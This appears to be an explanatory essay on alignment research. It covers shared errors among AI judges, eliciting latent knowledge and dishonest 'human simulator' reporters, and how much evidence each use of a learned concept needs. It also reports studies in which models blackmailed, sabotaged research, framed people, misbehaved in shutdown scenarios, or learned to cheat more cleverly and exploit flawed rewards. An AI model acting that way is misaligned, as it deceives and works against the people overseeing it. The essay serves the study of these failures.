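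For example, suppose five judges all give one answer 7 and another answer 5. The first answer may really be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all five judges may overrate the first. We can't tell which from the scores alone, and adding more judges with the same flaw would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Disagreement between judges wouldn't reveal the shared error either, because it reflects only the errors they don't share.

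The same reasoning applies to comparisons between representations. If every network's concept of a diamond includes perfect imitations, comparing the networks can't reveal that error. More evidence that models agree with each other, on ordinary or optimized inputs, can't by itself show that they agree with people.

There are two ways to avoid the proof's conclusion. One is to make an additional assumption about the errors, such as that the judges can't all be wrong in the same way. The natural abstraction view is an assumption of this kind. The other is to use evidence from outside the group, such as human judgments or answers that a computer can check.

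Outside evidence also contains errors, and a researcher who uses a single noisy source can't distinguish its noise from an error that all the judges share. Two sources with independent errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models from different families as possible sources. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so the two models tended to rank answers in opposite orders on open-ended questions, where people most need a judge.

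### How similar language models' mistakes are

Developers often combine models from different companies, hoping their errors will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

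Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of this may be due to mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models should agree when the key is wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a stricter form of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even though each comparison was between models from different developers. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

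Goel and colleagues present this as a counterpart to the finding by Huh and colleagues that more capable models have more similar representations. The two trends may have a common cause, but they have opposite implications for safety. If models are converging on an accurate picture of the world, they should make fewer mistakes, but different models could still make the same ones. For anyone using one model to check another, the similarity of the models' remaining mistakes matters more than their other similarities.

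Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Even after accounting for accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). A policy trained on such a judge's marks could earn reward by making the same mistakes as the judge.

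These studies compare models with an answer key, while *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also compares them with people. Nine language models from seven families classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

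On 51 of the 1,000 pairs, all nine models disagreed with the human majority. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of these shared errors, the models labeled a pair a contradiction when most people did not. The models seem to share a concept of contradiction that is somewhat broader than the human one. This is a small, measured instance of the problem with the diamond, because the models agree with each other and are mostly right, but include cases that people would leave out.

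Voting did little to correct this. The nine models' combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

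All these correlations were measured on ordinary questions. Optimization could make the errors less correlated, if it finds flaws peculiar to one judge, or more correlated, if the policy moves to a region where every judge extrapolates in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues observed both effects during reinforcement learning. Reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's answers, particularly if they had different pretraining, yet they shared the preference for lists. An ensemble removes much of the error peculiar to individual models, so the errors that remain for a policy to exploit are mostly shared.

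### What reinforcement learning does to representations

Reinforcement learning might also change the concepts inside the language model it optimizes. If it made different models' representations less similar, we could learn little about the systems people use from similarity measured before this training.

The available evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes representations surprisingly little. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning on a new task. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.94 to the original on a version of CKA that focuses on near neighbors. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed the representations more. *PRISM* (2026) found that each of three language models had nearly identical representations of encyclopedia articles,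 web text and math problems before and after reinforcement learning.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked for features (recurring patterns of activity) that exist in one version of a model but not another. Reinforcement learning introduced few new features and mostly kept the original ones, while supervised fine-tuning created many new features and suppressed others. However, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a policy's internal activity for the same question and answer differed significantly between training steps, and uses these differences to help a reward model adapt as the policy changes.

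These results compare a model with an earlier version of itself. There appears to be no published study of whether heavy reinforcement learning makes separately trained models more or less alike. If each model barely changes on ordinary text, two models that were similar before training should still be fairly similar afterwards. But a similarity score can stay close to 1 while a small direction that matters for one concept changes completely, and a model can start to exploit its judge by using its existing concepts differently. A direct test would compare separately trained models before and after such training, on both ordinary text and the unusual answers the training produces.

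## How much rigor ontology identification needs

A developer who finds what looks like the concept of a diamond inside an AI system still has to decide how much to rely on it. Paul Christiano sets the strictest standard. He looks for training methods that nobody can tell a plausible story of failure about, however the trained system works internally.

### A round against the breaker

In one round of Christiano and colleagues' builder–breaker game, the builder proposes penalizing reporters that use later parts of the predictor's calculation. The penalty is meant to favor a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out, over a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. The direct translator can get the information about the diamond partway through the calculation, while the human simulator seems to need the finished video.

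The breaker replies with a robber who first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. A reporter can therefore stop computing earlier than an honest one by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond will either be there or appear to be there. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors the dishonest reporter, and the builder has to start again, even if such robbers are rare.

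The breaker can only use a story in which the AI understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. A predictor with no concept of a diamond wouldn't count as a counterexample, because it would have no knowledge to report. So even the worst-case game requires the human concept to have some counterpart in the AI, but the counterpart needn't be simple, and training on human answers may not find it.

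The builder's solution must also use only a little more computation than training the AI without it. This is a problem for the idea of having AI assistants teach people everything the predictor knows. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training another to explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

### Why anyone would demand this much

The main reason is the fear that a method will suddenly stop working as AI improves. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out in 2021 that they could try many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and that models at the time were too weak to show the failures they feared. The point about weak models applies much less now that researchers can study real misbehavior, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

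Christiano and colleagues found that people who expect alignment to go well in practice seem to rely on one of two hopes. Some hope that honest answers will be easy to get even from extremely intelligent systems, because training on questions that people can answer will carry over to questions they can't. The case from convergence is one of the better arguments for this. Others hope that people can rely for a while on weaker systems, whose work they can break into pieces small enough to check, and that these systems will then help align their successors. That would require less of learned concepts, but people would still need to know how much work the weaker systems can do before their own concepts become unreliable.

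Worst-case research could help with both hopes even if it never finds a solution. A detailed story about how a method fails, such as the human simulator, gives experimenters a specific failure to test for. A method that loses to the breaker may still work well on real systems, and people who have already studied it can turn to it quickly when another method fails. These are reasons to do some worst-case research, but they don't show that developers should wait for it to succeed.

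### The case for following actual failures

It may be that no method works in every consistent story. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The team couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. If no method can meet the worst-case standard, the standard is of little use for choosing between imperfect methods, because a reporter that fails in one strange world and a reporter that fails in most ordinary worlds both fail it.

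Some researchers would rather fix failures as they occur. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped prove the catastrophic Goodhart results, left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because AI improves smoothly and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly argues that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. David "Davidad" Dalrymple now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

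Two large teams that study the inner workings of neural networks have moved in this direction. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where experiments can measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team there used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, and now spends more of its time on research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

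People can learn from failures only if they notice them and can recover. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that neither is assured, since models that developers penalize for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Repeatedly removing the failures that people see selects for failures that nobody sees. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves people less of that reasoning to read.

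Good behavior so far doesn't settle the question either. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. The dispute is mostly about which kind of failure will come first. Trial and error will probably teach people more than a worst-case argument would if the first failures are obvious and do little damage, but people need the argument beforehand if nobody can detect or undo those failures.

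### The research program in 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues called a worst-case solution the Alignment Research Center's plan A. Christiano has since spent two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now leads the center again. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Rob Wiblin describes the center's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

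In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem more precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. In their main example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so the reward can't depend directly on that. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world.

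Friedl and colleagues consider agents that choose the best policy however their environment changes. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every such agent ends up reporting what the evaluator would believe. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided the training method doesn't favor some agents over others that perform equally well.

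The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show how often training would produce the simulator. Real training favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and the argument from convergence is partly about which ones it favors. The theorem covers only feedback on behavior, so it might not apply to methods that examine the inside of an AI. Friedl and colleagues suggest research of this kind but don't offer a solution.

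Their result is a bigger problem for the hope that shared concepts would be enough. The difficulty remains even though they assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out any ontology mismatch. An AI could have exactly our concept of a diamond and still tell us what we would believe about the diamond rather than what it knows. Convergence would make a direct translator easier to write, but something else has to make training produce one.

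### How far agreement should move our beliefs

We can use Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence for convergence. Suppose a concept is either natural or merely convergent, meaning that learners share it only because their data and training are similar. Each finding multiplies the odds that the concept is natural by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the concept is natural divided by its probability if the concept is merely convergent.

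In this example with invented numbers, someone starts out 30% confident that the concept is natural. Agreement between networks and people on ordinary inputs is 95% likely if the concept is natural and 80% likely if it is merely convergent, since similar training would usually produce agreement anyway. Researchers then search for inputs on which the networks and people disagree. The chance that no such inputs exist is 60% for a natural concept and 10% for a merely convergent one. The first figure is only 60% because a network can learn a natural concept badly.

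| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the concept is natural |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| Agreement on ordinary inputs | 1.19 | 34% |
| The same, and a thorough search finds no disagreement | 6 | 75% |
| The same, and a thorough search finds a disagreement | 0.44 | 18% |
| The same, and a weak search finds no disagreement | 1.45 | 43% |

The thorough search always finds a disagreement if there is one, and the weak search finds it half the time. Agreement on ordinary inputs barely changes the belief, because both hypotheses predict it. A search can change the belief a lot in either direction, but only if it is good enough that finding no disagreement is evidence that there is none. Weak searches can mislead, as with the multi-resolution image classifier that seemed to resist attacks until researchers adapted their methods to it. The search also has to compare the models with people,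 because comparing them only with each other would miss the errors they share.

Repeating the ordinary test helps less than it might seem to, because the findings aren't independent. Once we know that fifty vision models agree about everyday photographs, we expect the fifty-first to agree too, under either hypothesis. If the findings were independent, ten of them with a ratio of 1.19 would multiply the odds by 5.6, nearly as much as one thorough search.

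People could rarely recognize the late-stage metamers of standard vision networks, which counts against those networks' concepts. The robust network's "cup" images were recognizable, which counts in favor of its concept, though the search was limited to natural-looking images. A sensible reader might therefore hold quite different beliefs about two networks that score similarly on photographs. Whether a 75% belief is enough depends on the purpose, and for some purposes relying on it could be reckless.

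### What each use requires

The table lists five uses of a concept, from least to most demanding, for a vault owner who accepts a 1% chance that a chosen plan is a fake.

| Use of the concept | Tolerable error | Evidence that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | About 1% of ordinary cases | Correct readings of ordinary cases |
| Filtering plans | A few missed fakes, if fakes are rare | Tests on fakes, including some that people designed to pass |
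| Choosing the best of 16 plans | One ordinary plan in 1,600 | Human checks of the winning plans |
| Training a policy against it | 1% of the trained policy's plans | Repeated checks of the policy by independent judges |
| Open-ended maximization | No attainable fake that outscores the best honest plan | An argument that covers untested plans |

The choice of 1% should depend on the stakes. If a search for better plans would cut the risk of burglary from 5% to 1%, it is worth running as long as it adds less than four percentage points of risk from fakes. The same calculation applies to an owner who could never replace the diamond, but that owner may want stronger evidence for each number.

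When people only read a concept, no optimizer is searching for its errors. About 300 correct readings in a row, on randomly chosen plans, show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. An error rate that low can still produce many false alarms. If one plan in 1,000 tampers with the camera, an alarm that catches every such plan but also goes off for 1% of the others will give about ten false alarms for each real one. This is acceptable if someone investigates each alarm.

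Better tools are making concepts easier to read. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a preliminary audit in which the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that around 90% of the units it examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. If that is correct, researchers have a much better chance of finding the part of a network that represents diamonds. But a unit whose main job is diamonds may also respond to perfect imitations, and an audit of ordinary text can't rule that out.

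A filter needs testing on bad plans specifically, since a sample of ordinary plans may contain hardly any. A filter that catches 90% of bad plans makes them ten times rarer, provided that nobody is trying to get past it. But if a planner keeps submitting different bad plans, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the filter has only a 12% chance of stopping all of the first 20. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy, and a planner that learns from its rejections will do better still.

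For best-of-16, the limit nε allows one disagreement in 1,600 ordinary plans. Confirming a rate that low on random plans would take about 4,800 human checks without a disagreement. Running the selection 300 times and checking only the winners takes 300 checks. If none of them is a fake, the rate of fakes among winners is below 1% with 95% confidence, wherever in the ranking the concept's errors lie. This test requires people who can recognize a fake when they see one, and the owner has to repeat it before using a larger n.

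When a policy is trained against the concept, tests on the original model's plans can't guarantee that the policy won't return fakes. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original model could in principle return a fake 1% of the time even if the original model's chance of returning one was about 1 in 10⁴³⁷. The evidence therefore has to come from the policy's own plans at many points during training. Those plans have to be checked by people, or by judges that play no part in the training and don't share the reward model's errors.

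Developers already combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that exhaustive testing is impossible and describes using fixed tests, observations of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehavior. In one study, models that often reasoned about being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would misbehave in real use, but the limits on selection and training depend on that rate.

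With open-ended maximization, the best-scoring plan may never appear in a sample, so sampling can't provide the evidence. The owner needs a reason to think that the best honest plan scores at least as high as any fake the planner could carry out. Christiano's standard makes sense here. The natural latents theorem might supply part of that reason if someone could bound its errors for every plan, instead of on average, and show that training finds the translation.

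Nobody has such an argument for a concept learned by a large neural network. Meanwhile, the owner can keep to less demanding uses, such as selecting lightly among plans drawn from a distribution in which fakes are known to be rare.

### Concepts of value

We can't check concepts such as honesty or harm by direct inspection, as we could check a vault's contents by opening it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how training in good behavior carries over to new situations. They put Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

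The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, still left the rate at 15%. When the assistant's answers also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) lowered it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude rewrote its first answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%. Training on the advice also improved the model's results on a broader assessment, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on dilemmas close to a test's can hide misalignment from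 that test without removing much of it elsewhere.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI was given a name other than Claude, so some of its good behavior seems to depend on it playing a particular character.

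In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show even more directly that examples can fail to determine which value a model learns. They trained two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy then favored pro-American policies, while the second favored accessible products in areas such as art and fashion, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026). This is an instance of premise 2 of the worst-case reply, that different concepts can fit the same data.

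The same experiments are encouraging for developers, who could use the documents to influence which concept the model learned. Training on explanations of the intended values before training on examples reduced misbehavior in shutdown scenarios from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that training small models on the reason for a behavior helps the behavior transfer, in tasks as simple as putting the final answer in a box.

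In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the failure of the obvious remedy in May. It also suggests that the better methods haven't solved the problem, because Anthropic had used them on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

All of this evidence concerns new situations, which similarity scores on ordinary inputs don't cover. But neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey reports a search for actions that score highly on Claude's concept of good behavior but that people would reject. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but the training rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit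 flawed rewards. Li and colleagues did not test their method under reinforcement learning.

A direct test would resemble the check on the vault's winning plans. One model would propose many plans for an ethically difficult task, Claude would choose the one it considered best, and people with time and expert help would judge the choice. If they rejected Claude's choices about as often when it picked from 10,000 plans as when it picked from 16, its concept would have survived that amount of selection on that kind of task. If they rejected more choices as the number of plans grew, the results would show roughly how much selection the concept can withstand, as long as the judges could still tell when a plan was misleading.
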